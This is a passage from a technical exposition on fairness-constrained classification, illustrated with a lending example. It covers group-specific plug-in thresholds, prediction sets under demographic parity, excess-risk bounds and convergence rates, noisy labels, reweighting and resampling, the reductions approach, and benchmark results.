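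The same framework covers limits on churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one. With a penalty λ on each change, the lender accepts someone the old model refused only if η is above 1/2 + λ/2, and refuses someone the old model accepted only if η is below 1/2 − λ/2. Two applicants with the same η can then get different decisions because the old model accepted one and refused the other.

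Chzhen and colleagues tested their general method with a referral cap on an income data set and a crime data set. It performed about as well as an earlier algorithm designed for that one task.

### Predicting a set of classes

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can return a set of every class that remains plausible. The risk is then the probability that the set omits the true class, and the lender limits the average number of classes in a set. Because the rule can include or leave out each class separately, it again applies a threshold to each one. Including class k captures the true class with probability η_k and adds one to the set's size, so the lender includes it when η_k > λ.

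With two classes and λ below 1/2, returning both labels is the same as abstaining under Chow's rule. At λ = 0.4, the lender returns both labels for applicants with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The sets then contain 1.2 labels on average and miss the true label for 16% of applicants.

Cohen, Denis and Hebiri (2025), in *Set to Be Fair*, add demographic parity, which here means that each class appears in the sets equally often in every group. They prove that, with continuously distributed class probabilities, the optimal rule includes class k for a member of group a when

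η_k(x,a) ≥ λ + γ_(k,a)/p_a,

where the γ values for each class sum to zero over the groups. One multiplier thus controls the size, and the others shift the threshold by class and group.

In the three-class example, suppose the prediction sets have an average size of 1.3 and λ = 0.30. The threshold for "on time" is 0.42 in group 1 and 0.18 in group 0, the thresholds for "default" are the reverse, and the threshold for "late" is 0.30 in both. Each class then appears in the sets at the same rate in both groups, and the sets miss the true class for 19% of applicants, compared with 30% for single predictions under parity. The parity constraint does not increase the risk at this size. If an applicant's probabilities are 0.20 for "on time", 0.60 for "late" and 0.20 for "default", the lender can add either of the other labels to "late" without changing the risk. It adds "default" in group 1 and "on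 time" in group 0, even though the applicants have the same probabilities.

Finding all the multipliers together can be slow when there are many classes, so Cohen and colleagues also propose a faster two-step method. The first step finds the best sets under the size limit alone and records how often each class appears overall. The second sets each group's thresholds to reproduce those frequencies. The result satisfies both constraints but generally has a higher risk than the optimum, because the first step fixes the frequencies without applying the parity constraint.

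In their simulations with four classes, the two methods had similar risk, and the faster one was more stable when the risk was close to zero. Without a parity constraint, larger sets widened the gap between groups. Enforcing parity reduced the largest gap in inclusion rates by up to 0.8 and increased risk slightly. The task on survey data from 1,885 people was to predict how recently each person had used cannabis, and the groups were people with and without a college degree. The optimal method's estimated rule brought the gap there close to zero, with about the same risk as the unconstrained sets.

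## When a plug-in rule recovers the constrained optimum

The thresholds so far come from the true class probabilities, which no lender knows. A plug-in rule uses the same formulas but replaces the unknown quantities with estimates. How close it comes to the constrained optimum depends on the estimates, but a lender can satisfy a constraint even with estimates too poor to give a low error rate.

### The two stages

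The lender first trains a model on past applicants to get an estimate η̂(x,a) of each class probability. Any method that outputs probabilities will do. The lender then searches for the multiplier λ on a held-out sample. For each candidate λ, it computes the group thresholds, counts the applicants they would accept, and compares the disparity with the tolerance δ. Zeng and colleagues call their version the Fair Plug-In Rule.

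The search is fast because the disparity never increases as λ rises. For exact demographic parity in the example population, the right λ is 0.118, and the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.5. The midpoint, 0.25, is too large because it gives a gap of −31 percentage points. The next midpoint, 0.125, is still slightly too large, with a gap of −1.6 points, and the one after that, 0.0625, is too small, with a gap of +12 points. Ten steps locate λ to within 0.0005.

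The second stage needs applicants who were not in the model's training data, because overfitting distorts thresholds chosen on that data. The same problem arises when a lender tunes a threshold for unequal costs. When Denis and colleagues reused the training data for the second stage in simulations with random forests, the resulting rule was sometimes less fair than the unconstrained one. Koyejo and colleagues split the data the same way for F1 and similar measures, estimating probabilities on one part and tuning the threshold on the other.

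For demographic parity, the held-out sample needs only features and group membership, not labels, so a lender can include the applicants it refused. Chzhen and colleagues combined labelled and unlabelled data for equal opportunity in 2019, and Denis and colleagues did so for demographic parity with several classes.

### From errors in the probabilities to errors in the decisions

Suppose λ is fixed and the lender knows the weights w. For demographic parity, it knows them if it knows the group sizes. The penalised risk of a rule f is E[f(1 − 2η + λw)] plus a constant. The best rule accepts when η exceeds θ = 1/2 + λw/2, and the plug-in rule accepts when η̂ exceeds the same θ.

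Where the two rules agree, the plug-in rule loses nothing. Where they disagree, it loses |1 − 2η + λw|, which equals 2|η − θ|. But they can disagree only if θ lies between η and η̂, so |η − θ| is at most |η̂ − η|. Averaging over the population gives

excess penalised risk ≤ 2E[|η̂ − η|].

An average error of one percentage point in the probabilities therefore adds at most two points of penalised risk. For equal opportunity, the weight contains η, so the corresponding bound multiplies each group's errors by the factor that rescales its class probabilities. In the example population, these factors are 0.838 for group 1 and 1.242 for group 0, so the bound is more sensitive to errors in group 0.

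The ordinary error rate would be misleading here, because a rule that breaks the limit can make fewer errors than the constrained optimum. In their minimax paper, Zeng and colleagues instead use the excess penalised risk, which they call fairness-aware excess risk. When the limit binds, this excess risk equals the rule's additional error relative to the constrained optimum, plus λ times the amount by which its disparity exceeds δ.

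The lender must also estimate the thresholds. If it uses θ̂ in place of θ, the two rules can disagree only where |η − θ| is at most |η̂ − η| + |θ̂ − θ|, so the bound becomes

excess penalised risk ≤ 2E[|η̂ − η|] + 2E[|θ̂ − θ|].

Under demographic parity, θ̂ depends on the estimates of λ and of the group's share of the population. The formula for θ̂ divides by that share, so estimation is hardest for small groups. Sharma and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is large enough to estimate a threshold when λ is fixed. To get within 0.02 of the right threshold with 95% probability, it requires about 1,200 applicants when the example groups are equally large, and about 81,000 to estimate group 0's threshold when that group makes up a tenth of the population. These sample sizes are very conservative. A normal approximation suggests that about 130 and 3,200 applicants, respectively,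 would be enough.

Sharma and colleagues' guarantees apply to a λ chosen in advance, whereas bisection chooses λ from the data. They acknowledge this and note that a proof for bisection needs a bound that holds for all λ at once. They expect such a bound to exist because the thresholds form a simple family. Koyejo and colleagues had already proved a bound of this kind for thresholds on a single score. Denis and colleagues' theorem covers the whole procedure for demographic parity. Their classifier's excess penalised risk is at most a constant times the sum of four terms: the average error of the probabilities, the error in the group shares, log(N)/√N for a held-out sample of size N, and the size of the random noise they add to the scores.

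### What satisfies the constraint and what keeps the error low

Whether a rule satisfies demographic parity depends only on the share of each group it accepts. The lender can measure these shares in the held-out sample even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. Denis and colleagues prove that the expected disparity is at most δ + C/√N, however inaccurate the estimated probabilities are. The constant C depends only on the number of classes and the smaller group's share.

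Suppose a model overestimates every class probability in group 0 by 0.05. With the old λ of 0.118, the lender would accept 38.2% of group 1 and 44.6% of group 0. But the second stage finds a λ of 0.090, with which the lender accepts 41.0% of each group. The error rate is 26.6%, compared with the optimal 26.5%. If the model's scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the second stage would still achieve parity by accepting half of each group at random, but the error rate would be 50%.

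Equal opportunity is harder to check because counting accepted repayers requires repayment labels in the held-out sample or a substitute for them. Sharma and colleagues sum the class probabilities of a group's accepted applicants and divide by the sum for the whole group. This gives the true positive rate if the probabilities are right. Suppose half of a group has a class probability of 0.8, the other half has 0.2, and the lender accepts the better half. The true positive rate is 80%. If the model outputs 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the lender makes the same decisions but estimates a rate of 60%. Under equal opportunity, bad probabilities can therefore break the constraint as well as raise the error.

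### Where the method fails

The estimated probabilities must approach the true ones as the data grow. Suppose low, middle and high earners are equally common and repay with probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3. A logistic regression on income can only rise or fall with income, so it predicts a repayment probability of about 0.47 for everybody, and the lender refuses everyone. The error rate is 46.7%, against 26.7% for the best rule, and more data will not help. The rule still satisfies demographic parity exactly, because it refuses everyone in both groups.

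Searching over λ also requires a linear constraint. Under predictive parity, a search over ordinary thresholds can miss the optimum even if the lender knows all the probabilities, as in the population where half of group 0 was certain to repay.

When many applicants lie exactly at a threshold, a small estimation error can violate the constraint while barely changing the penalised risk. In the scorecard example, three quarters of group 0 lay exactly on the threshold of 0.3. An estimate of 0.301 for these applicants would lead the lender to accept all of group 0, while an estimate of 0.299 would lead it to accept only a quarter.

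Denis and colleagues add noise of at most 0.00001 to each score, so the search can split a block of equal scores at any point. Zeng and colleagues' minimax method, FairBayes-DDP+, treats everyone within a narrow band around the threshold as tied and classifies them at random. The band has to be wide enough to cover the errors in the estimated probabilities. In theory and in their simulations, a wider band controls the disparity better but makes the excess penalised risk fall more slowly.

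Each group also needs enough held-out applicants. With only 20 people from group 0, one person changes that group's acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, and the standard error of a 38% acceptance rate is 11 points, even if group 1 has thousands of applicants.

Finally, the population must stay the same between training and use. Suppose group 0 catches up with group 1, so that both have uniformly distributed class probabilities, while the probability for any given set of features stays the same. The model is still correct, but the old thresholds now accept 38.2% of group 1 (threshold 0.618) and 61.8% of group 0 (threshold 0.382). A single threshold of 1/2 would satisfy parity exactly and lower the error rate from 26.4% to 25%. The lender can correct the thresholds without new labels by repeating the second stage on recent applications. If the relation between features and repayment has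 changed, the lender must also retrain the model.

Fan and colleagues study the best rule under a cap on the false positive rate and a limit on the gap in true positive rates. They prove that this rule does not depend on the overall share of repayers, as long as the distribution of features within each combination of group and label and the mix of groups within each label stay the same. If only the share of repayers changed, the rule's thresholds on the class probability would move, but it would accept the same people.

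### How fast the excess risk falls

The bound of twice the average error is usually loose, because only errors near a threshold change decisions. For the model that overestimates group 0 by 0.05, the bound allows 5 percentage points of excess penalised risk at the old λ, but the actual excess is 0.16 points.

The margin condition requires that the share of applicants whose class probability is within ε of their threshold be at most a constant times ε^γ, for some γ. If no estimate is off by more than ε, only these applicants can receive a wrong decision, and the loss from each wrong decision is at most 2ε. The excess is therefore at most a constant times ε^(1+γ). In the example population γ = 1, so halving the errors in the probabilities cuts the excess to about a quarter.

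How quickly ε shrinks depends on the number of features, d, and on the smoothness of the class probability, β. With β = 1, for instance, a small change in the features changes the class probability at most in proportion. The best attainable estimation error with n labelled examples is of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). Audibert and Tsybakov, in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007), combined this with the margin condition and proved that a plug-in rule without constraints achieves the best possible rate,

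n^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)).

When β = 1 and γ = 1, halving the excess takes about 2.8 times as much data with one feature and 64 times as much with ten.

Denis and colleagues reach nearly the same rate under demographic parity for β = 1 and γ = 1. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is of order n^(−2/(2+d)) or 1/N, whichever is larger. The unlabelled sample can therefore grow much more slowly than the labelled one, and with ten features (d = 10), N only has to grow like the sixth root of n.

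Zeng and colleagues asked whether a limit on demographic disparity makes learning harder for every possible method. When the limit binds and the disparity changes continuously with λ, the lowest achievable excess in the worst case is of order

n^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) + n^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)),

and FairBayes-DDP+ achieves it. The added term is the cost of locating the thresholds. With n applicants, the lender knows an acceptance rate to within about n^(−1/2). If few applicants are near the threshold, moving it by ε changes the acceptance rate by only about ε^γ, so the threshold itself remains uncertain by about n^(−1/(2γ)). A sparsely populated region makes mistakes rarer but the right threshold harder to find.

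The added term matters only if γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β), which is never true when γ = 1. With four features, β = 1 and γ = 4, the excess falls like n^(−5/8) instead of n^(−5/6). (In the preprint's lower bound on the number of applicants near the threshold, the exponent 1/γ is probably a misprint for γ, because 1/γ contradicts the upper bound when γ is above 1, while γ gives the stated rate.) The constraint leaves the rate unchanged if the limit does not bind or if the disparity jumps past δ at a single value of λ.

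Their simulations had two features, β = 1, γ = 1 and a target of exact parity.

| Training examples | Excess penalised risk | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 6.6 points |
| 400 | 0.018 | 3.5 points |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 2.0 points |
| 12,800 | 0.002 | 1.0 point |

The excess falls somewhat faster than the worst-case rate of n^(−1/2), and the disparity somewhat more slowly than that.

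### Guarantees for most samples

Even when the expected disparity is small, an individual lender can get an unlucky sample. If the limit binds and the lender chooses λ so that the held-out disparity equals δ, the true disparity will exceed δ about half the time. The simplest remedy is to aim for a held-out disparity below δ. For demographic parity, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the errors in the acceptance rates at all thresholds at once. With 10,000 held-out applicants in each group, both rates are accurate to within 1.5 percentage points with at least 95% probability, whatever the model. The disparity is then accurate to within 3 points, so a lender who must keep it below 5 can aim for 2.

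Fan and colleagues build such a safety margin into Neyman–Pearson classification. Suppose the lender may accept at most 10% of defaulters and has the scores of 100 held-out defaulters. A threshold that accepts exactly 10 of them would break the cap about half the time. The lender therefore sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, with k above 90. The false positive rate among all defaulters then exceeds 10% only if at least k of the 100 fall among the lowest-scoring 90% of all defaulters. The binomial probability of this is 5.8% for k = 95 and 2.4% for k = 96. A lender who tolerates a 5% risk of breaking the cap chooses k = 96, which accepts only 4 of the 100. With 1,000 held-out defaulters, the lender could accept about 84, or 8.4%, so more data makes the rule less strict.

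With fewer than 29 defaulters, no threshold from the sample is safe enough. Even the highest score among 28 defaulters has a 5.2% (0.9^28) chance of falling in the lowest 90% of the distribution.

To add equal opportunity, Fan and colleagues first find a safe threshold for each group and then consider only higher ones, since raising a threshold cannot increase the false positive rate. For each pair of these higher thresholds, one per group, they estimate the probability that the gap in true positive rates exceeds its tolerance. Among the pairs where this probability is low enough, they choose the one that refuses the fewest held-out repayers. The guarantee for the false positive rate holds at any sample size above the minimum, while the guarantee for the gap includes an error that vanishes as the number of repayers in each group grows. Both guarantees hold even if the class probabilities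 are inaccurate, though a poor model leads to more refused repayers. The proof assumes continuously distributed scores.

In Fan and colleagues' worked example, the lender knows the distribution of a single feature. It is normal, with mean 0 for defaulters and 4 for repayers, and its standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. All four combinations of group and label are equally common. Capping the false positive rate at 10% and the gap in true positive rates at 10 percentage points leads to thresholds of 3.20 in the first group and 2.53 in the second, and the lender refuses 26.2% of repayers. For the cap on false positives alone, Fan and colleagues give a common threshold of 2.58, which refuses 19.8%. That is not the best rule, because the same value of the feature implies different likelihood ratios in the two groups. Thresholds of about 2.08 and 2.73 also meet the cap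 and refuse only 18.2%. The limit on the gap therefore raises the share of repayers refused by 8 percentage points, not 6.4.

### When the lender has only a score

Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau and never see the features behind it. Let μ(s,a) be the share of repayers among members of group a with score s. A rule based only on the score and the group has to treat all these people alike, so the penalised risk depends on their class probabilities only through the average, μ(s,a). Repeating the earlier derivation with μ in place of η shows that the best such rule under demographic parity accepts when

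μ(s,a) > 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ/(2p_a).

If the score is calibrated within each group, μ(s,a) equals s and the lender can apply the thresholds to the score directly. Calibration over the whole population is not enough. Suppose a score of 0.5 corresponds to a repayment rate of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, and the thresholds are 0.55 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 0. A lender who compares the score itself with the thresholds refuses the applicants from group 1 and accepts those from group 0, but comparing the repayment rates with the thresholds gives the opposite, correct decisions.

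A calibrated score can still be uninformative. In the example population, suppose the bureau reports only whether an applicant's class probability is above or below 1/2. The repayment rates in the upper and lower bands are 75% and 25% in group 1, and 67% and 22% in group 0. A score that reports these rates is perfectly calibrated, but no later adjustment of it can recover the information the bureau left out. The best rule based on this score under exact demographic parity accepts everyone in the upper band in group 0 and a random half of the upper band in group 1. Its error rate is 31.3%, compared with 26.5% for a lender who knows the class probabilities.

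### Correcting a model from a restricted class

A model can also lose the necessary information in training. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), proved that correcting a finished model for equalised odds can be far from optimal. They gave a nearly optimal statistical procedure for training with the constraint, but argued that it is computationally intractable, so they proposed a weaker constraint that makes training practical.

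For example, suppose two groups are equally large, and 95% of group 1 but only 5% of group 0 would repay. For 90% of applicants in each group, a yes-or-no feature correctly predicts whether they would repay. If the model may use only one input, the most accurate choice is the group, which gives an error rate of 5%. The model then accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, so its output only identifies the applicant's group. Any correction based on that output must treat all members of a group alike, so equalised odds requires the same acceptance rate for both groups, and the error rate rises to 50%. A model that used the feature instead would satisfy equalised odds exactly with an error rate of 10%.

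This gap comes from the restriction on the model. A richer model that uses both inputs would estimate repayment probabilities in group 1 of 0.99 for applicants with the favourable feature and 0.68 for those without it. In group 0, the estimates would be 0.32 and 0.01. Thresholds of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 then accept exactly the applicants with the feature, which is the best rule under equalised odds. But the lender has to keep the probabilities until it applies these thresholds. If it first converts them to decisions with a threshold of 1/2, the decisions again depend only on the group.

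Richer models need more data, so the reply is strongest for lenders with many records. If a lender must use a short scorecard, because a regulator requires one or because it has too little data for a richer model, training with the constraint can find a better rule than correcting the scorecard afterwards.

### Noisy and crowdsourced labels

Random label errors can leave the plug-in rule unchanged. Suppose 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, independently of everything else. With enough data, the model then learns 0.1 + 0.8η instead of η, which keeps 1/2 fixed and shrinks all distances from it by a fifth. Under demographic parity and equal error costs, the second stage finds a λ that is a fifth smaller and produces the same rule.

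Equal opportunity does not have this protection if the lender measures the true positive rates with the noisy labels. In the example population, 10% of the people labelled as repayers in group 1 would actually be defaulters, compared with 18% in group 0, where defaulters are more common, so equalizing the rates on these labels would not equalize them among actual repayers.

Many data sets combine labels from several annotators using a rule such as majority vote. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that voting can make a disparity worse when the crowd is small. Suppose each annotator gives a positive label to 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, and the votes are independent within each group. A single annotator has a gap of 10 percentage points, but a majority vote of five has a gap of 18.6.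 The paper bounds this growth, and for annotators with similar biases the bound grows like the square root of their number. The bound relies on votes being independent within each group, which is unrealistic if the annotators respond to the same evidence about each person.

As a crowd of sufficiently reliable annotators grows, the disparity of their combined labels converges exponentially fast to that of the true labels. Majority vote requires more than two thirds of the annotators to be at least 75% accurate if the rest may be wrong every time. A Bayesian vote, given each annotator's accuracy, requires much less and can even use the answers of someone who is usually wrong by reversing them.

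The disparity in the true labels may itself exceed the limit, so Singer and colleagues add a second stage like that of Denis and colleagues. The added stage randomises at the thresholds because the estimated probability, based on five votes and no other features, takes only a few values.

Noise is a more serious problem for a lender who wants to know the lowest achievable error rate. Sharma and colleagues estimate the trade-off curve from class probabilities alone, and their proofs assume that these probabilities are exact. In one experiment, they used logistic regression estimates and got a curve below those of nearly all competing methods, but that alone does not show that the curve is right. If a model outputs 0.9 for applicants who repay 70% of the time, the method estimates a 10% error rate for them, even though no rule based on the same features can do better than 30%.

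## Reaching the same rule by reweighting, and results on data

A plug-in rule moves the thresholds after training. A lender can instead leave the threshold at 1/2, the default in most learning software, and reweight the training examples, as in the earlier use of class weights for unequal costs. Under a fairness constraint, the weights depend on the group as well as the label. With exact probabilities, reweighting leads to the same rule as the group thresholds.

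### Error costs for each group

Suppose the lender knows the optimal threshold θ_a for each group. In training, it assigns a cost of θ_a to accepting a defaulter from group a and 1 − θ_a to refusing a repayer from that group. The cost parameter for group a is then θ_a, so by the earlier cost formula, accepting has the lower expected cost exactly when η > θ_a. Zeng and colleagues call this Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification and prove that the classifier minimising the expected cost is the constrained optimum.

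Under exact demographic parity, the thresholds in the example population are 0.618 and 0.382, which gives these costs:

| | Accepting a defaulter | Refusing a repayer |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Group 0 | 0.382 | 0.618 |

In group 1, a default counts 1.62 times as much as refusing an applicant who would have repaid. In group 0, refusing such an applicant counts 1.62 times as much as a default. For a group 1 applicant with a 0.6 probability of repaying, the expected loss is 0.247 from accepting and 0.229 from refusing, so the lender refuses. For a group 0 applicant with a 0.4 probability, the expected loss is 0.229 from accepting and 0.247 from refusing, so the lender accepts.

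The two costs in each group add up to 1 only by convention. Doubling both costs for one group changes nothing if the lender fits a separate model to each group, as Zeng and colleagues do. If one model serves both groups, the scale can matter, and the lender should take the costs from the Lagrangian. Accepting someone with label Y adds 1 − 2Y + λw to the penalised total, where w uses the actual label in place of η. For demographic parity, this gives exactly twice the costs in the table. For equal opportunity, accepting a defaulter costs 1 in either group, while refusing a repayer costs 0.68 in group 1 and 1.49 in group 0. Scaling each group's costs to add up to 1 keeps the ratio within each group but gives group 0's errors too little weight relative to group 1's.

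The Lagrangian costs also work for a lender that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions. A model trained without group as an input averages the costs over everyone with the same features, which produces the feature-dependent threshold of the best blind rule. The same formula for the training weights therefore leads to the group-aware optimum or the blind one, depending on whether group is an input, though the value of λ that meets the tolerance differs between the two.

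### Resampling each group and label

The lender can change the data instead of the costs. Zeng and colleagues' Fair Up- and Down-Sampling multiplies the number of repayers in group a by 1 − θ_a and the number of defaulters by θ_a, up to a constant for each group. At an input with class probability η, the odds of repayment in the new data are

η(1 − θ_a) / [(1 − η)θ_a],

which exceed 1 exactly when η > θ_a. A model that cuts at even odds on the new data therefore applies the group thresholds to the original population.

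Here is what happens to 1,000 applicants from the example population under exact demographic parity, if the lender keeps the two groups the same size:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repayers | 250 | 191 |
| Group 1, defaulters | 250 | 309 |
| Group 0, repayers | 167 | 224 |
| Group 0, defaulters | 333 | 276 |

The new base rates are 38% in group 1 and 45% in group 0, so the resampled data are imbalanced in the opposite direction from the original data. A lender that made both base rates equal to the overall 5/12 would get thresholds of 0.583 and 0.412, and its acceptance rates would still differ by 7 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues make the general point that data satisfying a fairness criterion do not guarantee a fair classifier, because the features of future applicants still depend on the group.

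FAWOS, an earlier method by Salazar and colleagues, adds artificial repayers only to the disadvantaged group, group 0. At its basic setting, it adds enough to give both groups the same odds of repayment. If the artificial repayers resembled real ones, this would lower group 0's threshold to 1/3 and leave group 1's at 1/2. The acceptance gap would be 5.6 points and the error rate 26.7%, compared with 25.9% for the best rule with that gap. FAWOS loses accuracy because it moves only one of the two thresholds.

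The lender does not know θ_a in advance. Zeng and colleagues' two training methods both search for λ by bisection, fitting a new model at each step and measuring its disparity. The printed pseudocode for the midpoint of the search range has a minus sign where there should be a plus. Drawing a fresh sample at every step made the results unstable, so Zeng and colleagues keep the previous sample and only add or remove cases. To save time with neural networks, they train for a quarter of the usual period and then adjust λ 15 times while training continues.

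### The reductions approach

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues find the multipliers and the classifier together. They use a reduction, which solves one learning problem with methods built for another. Theirs solves fair classification with any algorithm that can train with unequal error costs. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) uses their work as an example of the technique.

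The approach treats the Lagrangian as a game. One player picks a classifier to make R(f) + λD(f) small, and the other picks λ to make the penalty large. Under exact parity, each round has two steps:

1. The learner trains a classifier with the error costs for the current λ.
2. The other player measures the classifier's disparity and moves λ in proportion to it, up if group 1 has the higher rate and down if group 0 does.

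With a tolerance δ, the second step also pulls λ towards zero, so λ shrinks when the gap is smaller than δ. The method returns the classifiers from every round, and the lender picks one at random for each applicant.

The scorecard example with many ties shows why the method needs this mixture. Half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 have a class probability of 0.8, and everyone else has 0.3. λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.3 times the gap in each round. The first classifier accepts 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 0, so λ rises to 0.075. The next two classifiers make the same decisions, so λ rises to 0.15 and then 0.225. Group 0's threshold is now 0.275, so the fourth classifier accepts everyone in group 0. The gap is now −50 points, so λ falls back to 0.075 and the cycle repeats.

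No single classifier in this cycle comes close to parity. But in two of every three rounds the classifier accepts 25% of group 0, and in the other it accepts 100%, so the average is 50%, the same as for group 1. This mixture is the optimal lottery calculated earlier, with an error rate of 31.25%.

When class probabilities vary continuously and the model can represent any rule, smaller steps let λ settle and the classifiers become nearly identical. With a restricted family of models, the best classifier can keep switching from one member to another, and the mixture remains necessary. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* extends the game to several classes and bounds its distance from equilibrium after T rounds by the average training error plus a term proportional to 1/√T, so halving that term takes four times as many rounds. The paper gets a deterministic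 classifier by fixing λ at its average over the rounds and training once more.

### Where the routes part

With exact probabilities and unrestricted models, thresholds, cost weights, resampling and the game all reach the constrained optimum, apart from ties. They differ when the model is too simple. In the earlier example from Woodworth and colleagues' work, a model could use either the applicant's group or a feature that predicted repayment correctly for 90% of people. Correcting the finished group-only model gave a 50% error rate. Under equal opportunity, the learner in the reductions game can instead switch to the feature. The group-only model has a 5% error rate and a 100-point gap in true positive rates, while the model with the feature has a 10% error rate and no gap, so the learner switches once λ passes 0.05. With a tolerance of 20 points, the best mixture uses the group-only model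 a fifth of the time and has a 9% error rate.

Very flexible models can cause the opposite problem. As the tests of class weights showed, the weights may hardly affect a model that fits its training labels almost perfectly, but moving its threshold still does.

The methods also differ in convenience. Zeng and colleagues note that resampling and threshold changes work with standard training software but may conflict with some data protection rules, whereas cost weighting may require changing the training objective. When the tolerance changes, the plug-in rule needs only another threshold search, while the other methods need retraining.

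### Simulations with a known optimum

Zeng and colleagues first tested their three methods where they could calculate the right answer. They drew features from normal distributions that differed by group and label, in such a way that logistic regression could represent the true class probabilities. Each run used 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases. The plug-in rule gave these results for demographic parity:

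| Limit on the gap | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy achieved | Average gap achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 72.2% | 1.3 points |
| 10 points | 73.6% | 73.6% | 10.0 points |
| 20 points | 74.6% | 74.6% | 20.0 points |
| 30 points | 75.3% | 75.3% | 30.0 points |

Resampling and cost weighting matched these accuracies to within 0.1 points. The remaining 1.3-point gap at exact parity is mostly sampling noise. With about 3,500 test cases from one group and 1,500 from the other, even a rule with equal rates would show an average gap of a little over 1 point.

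These results confirm the theory when its assumptions hold. They cannot show which method works best when the model is wrong, because logistic regression was the correct model here.

### Benchmarks and access to the group

On real data, as in the example population, methods that are allowed to use group membership when predicting have an advantage over those that aren't. The recent comparisons differ in whether they allow this.

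| Comparison | Data | Use of the group at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, law school | Their three methods use it; the paper does not say whether the rivals do |
| Chen and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, CelebA | Their method does not need it; the rival post-processing methods do |
| *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* | Adult, ENEM, ACSIncome, CelebA | No method uses it |
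| Jiang and Dobriban | COMPAS, ACSIncome | The task allows it |
| *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* | Adult, COMPAS, CelebA, UTKFace | The new method and the plug-in rule use it; the main text does not say for the others |
| Sharma and colleagues | Synthetic data, CIFAR-10H, Adult | The estimated optimum uses it; the main text does not say for the rivals |

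Adult and ACSIncome record incomes, ENEM comes from a Brazilian school examination, and CelebA and UTKFace contain face photographs. CIFAR-10H contains images that many people have labelled.

Zeng and colleagues trained small neural networks 50 times on each of their three data sets, with a different random split each time. The table shows, in percentage points, how closely their methods matched a chosen limit on the gap in acceptance rates.

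| Data | Limit | Resampling | Cost weights | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Adult | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 6 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| Law school | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Law school | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The plug-in rule was the most reliable overall. Among the non-zero limits, cost weights on COMPAS missed the limit by the most, and the gap there also varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 4.7 points). Even when the average gap is near the limit, many individual runs exceed it.

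They then compared each method with two others of the same type. FAWOS lost more accuracy than resampling at every level of disparity. Resampling also reached parity, unlike a method that edits the data until positive outcomes are equally common in both groups. They compared cost weighting with a method that adds a fairness penalty to training and with adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the group from the classifier's output. Cost weighting did better than both on COMPAS and about as well on the other two data sets. Adversarial training was unstable.

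The plug-in rule performed about as well as the two post-processing methods it was compared with, one of which was Chen and colleagues' bias score method. Zeng and colleagues expected this because all three estimate the same optimum. Chen and colleagues report that their method outperformed methods that intervene during training and was competitive with post-processing methods that need group membership. This result is stronger because their method is blind to group membership.

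### A simple baseline that was hard to beat

The similarity of the post-processing results fits an earlier finding. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared a simple post-processing baseline with other fairness methods on a variety of data sets, and the baseline matched or beat all of them.

Theory helps explain this result. If a model estimates the class probabilities well, the thresholds already come close to the constrained optimum, so a more elaborate method can improve little on them. Such a method can help more when the base model is poor or restricted, and Cruz and Hardt cite examples of this from Woodworth and colleagues. Comparisons can mislead if the methods start from different models, because a method with a more accurate network may look better at every level of disparity even if it handles the constraint worse.

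### Several classes

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* tested a training method based on the game and a post-processing method based on the adjusted scores. It used logistic regression for Adult, neural networks for ENEM and ACSIncome, and a larger image network for CelebA. All the tasks except Adult had at least four classes. The paper compared the training method with four other methods and the post-processing method with three. It left out methods that were group-aware or worked only for two classes, including Agarwal and colleagues' method.

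Both new methods had better trade-offs overall than their rivals, and the advantage was larger for the training method. Combining them, by training until the disparity fell below a set level and then post-processing, usually gave results between those of the two methods alone.

Imposing the constraint sometimes raised accuracy, as with equalised odds on Adult. The paper attributes this to a reduction in bias. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on the same population, so a real improvement means the unconstrained model was not the Bayes classifier. The fairness penalty may have reduced overfitting, or training may have found a better model by chance.

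### Changing the trade-off after training

With the plug-in rule, a lender does not have to retrain its model when a regulator tightens the tolerance. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* tries to improve on this rule with a method called GFB. Before the final prediction, GFB transforms the features so that class probabilities between 1/2 and the threshold for exact parity move closer to the parity threshold. The lender then searches for thresholds as usual.

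The motivation is a theorem that splits accuracy at tolerance δ into accuracy at exact parity and the gain from relaxing the constraint. Moving probabilities towards the parity threshold increases the gain, because each decision that reverts when the constraint is relaxed then improves accuracy more. But the theorem does not guarantee that accuracy at exact parity stays the same. No transformation of the features can beat the constrained optimum based on the original features, so any real improvement must come from better estimates.

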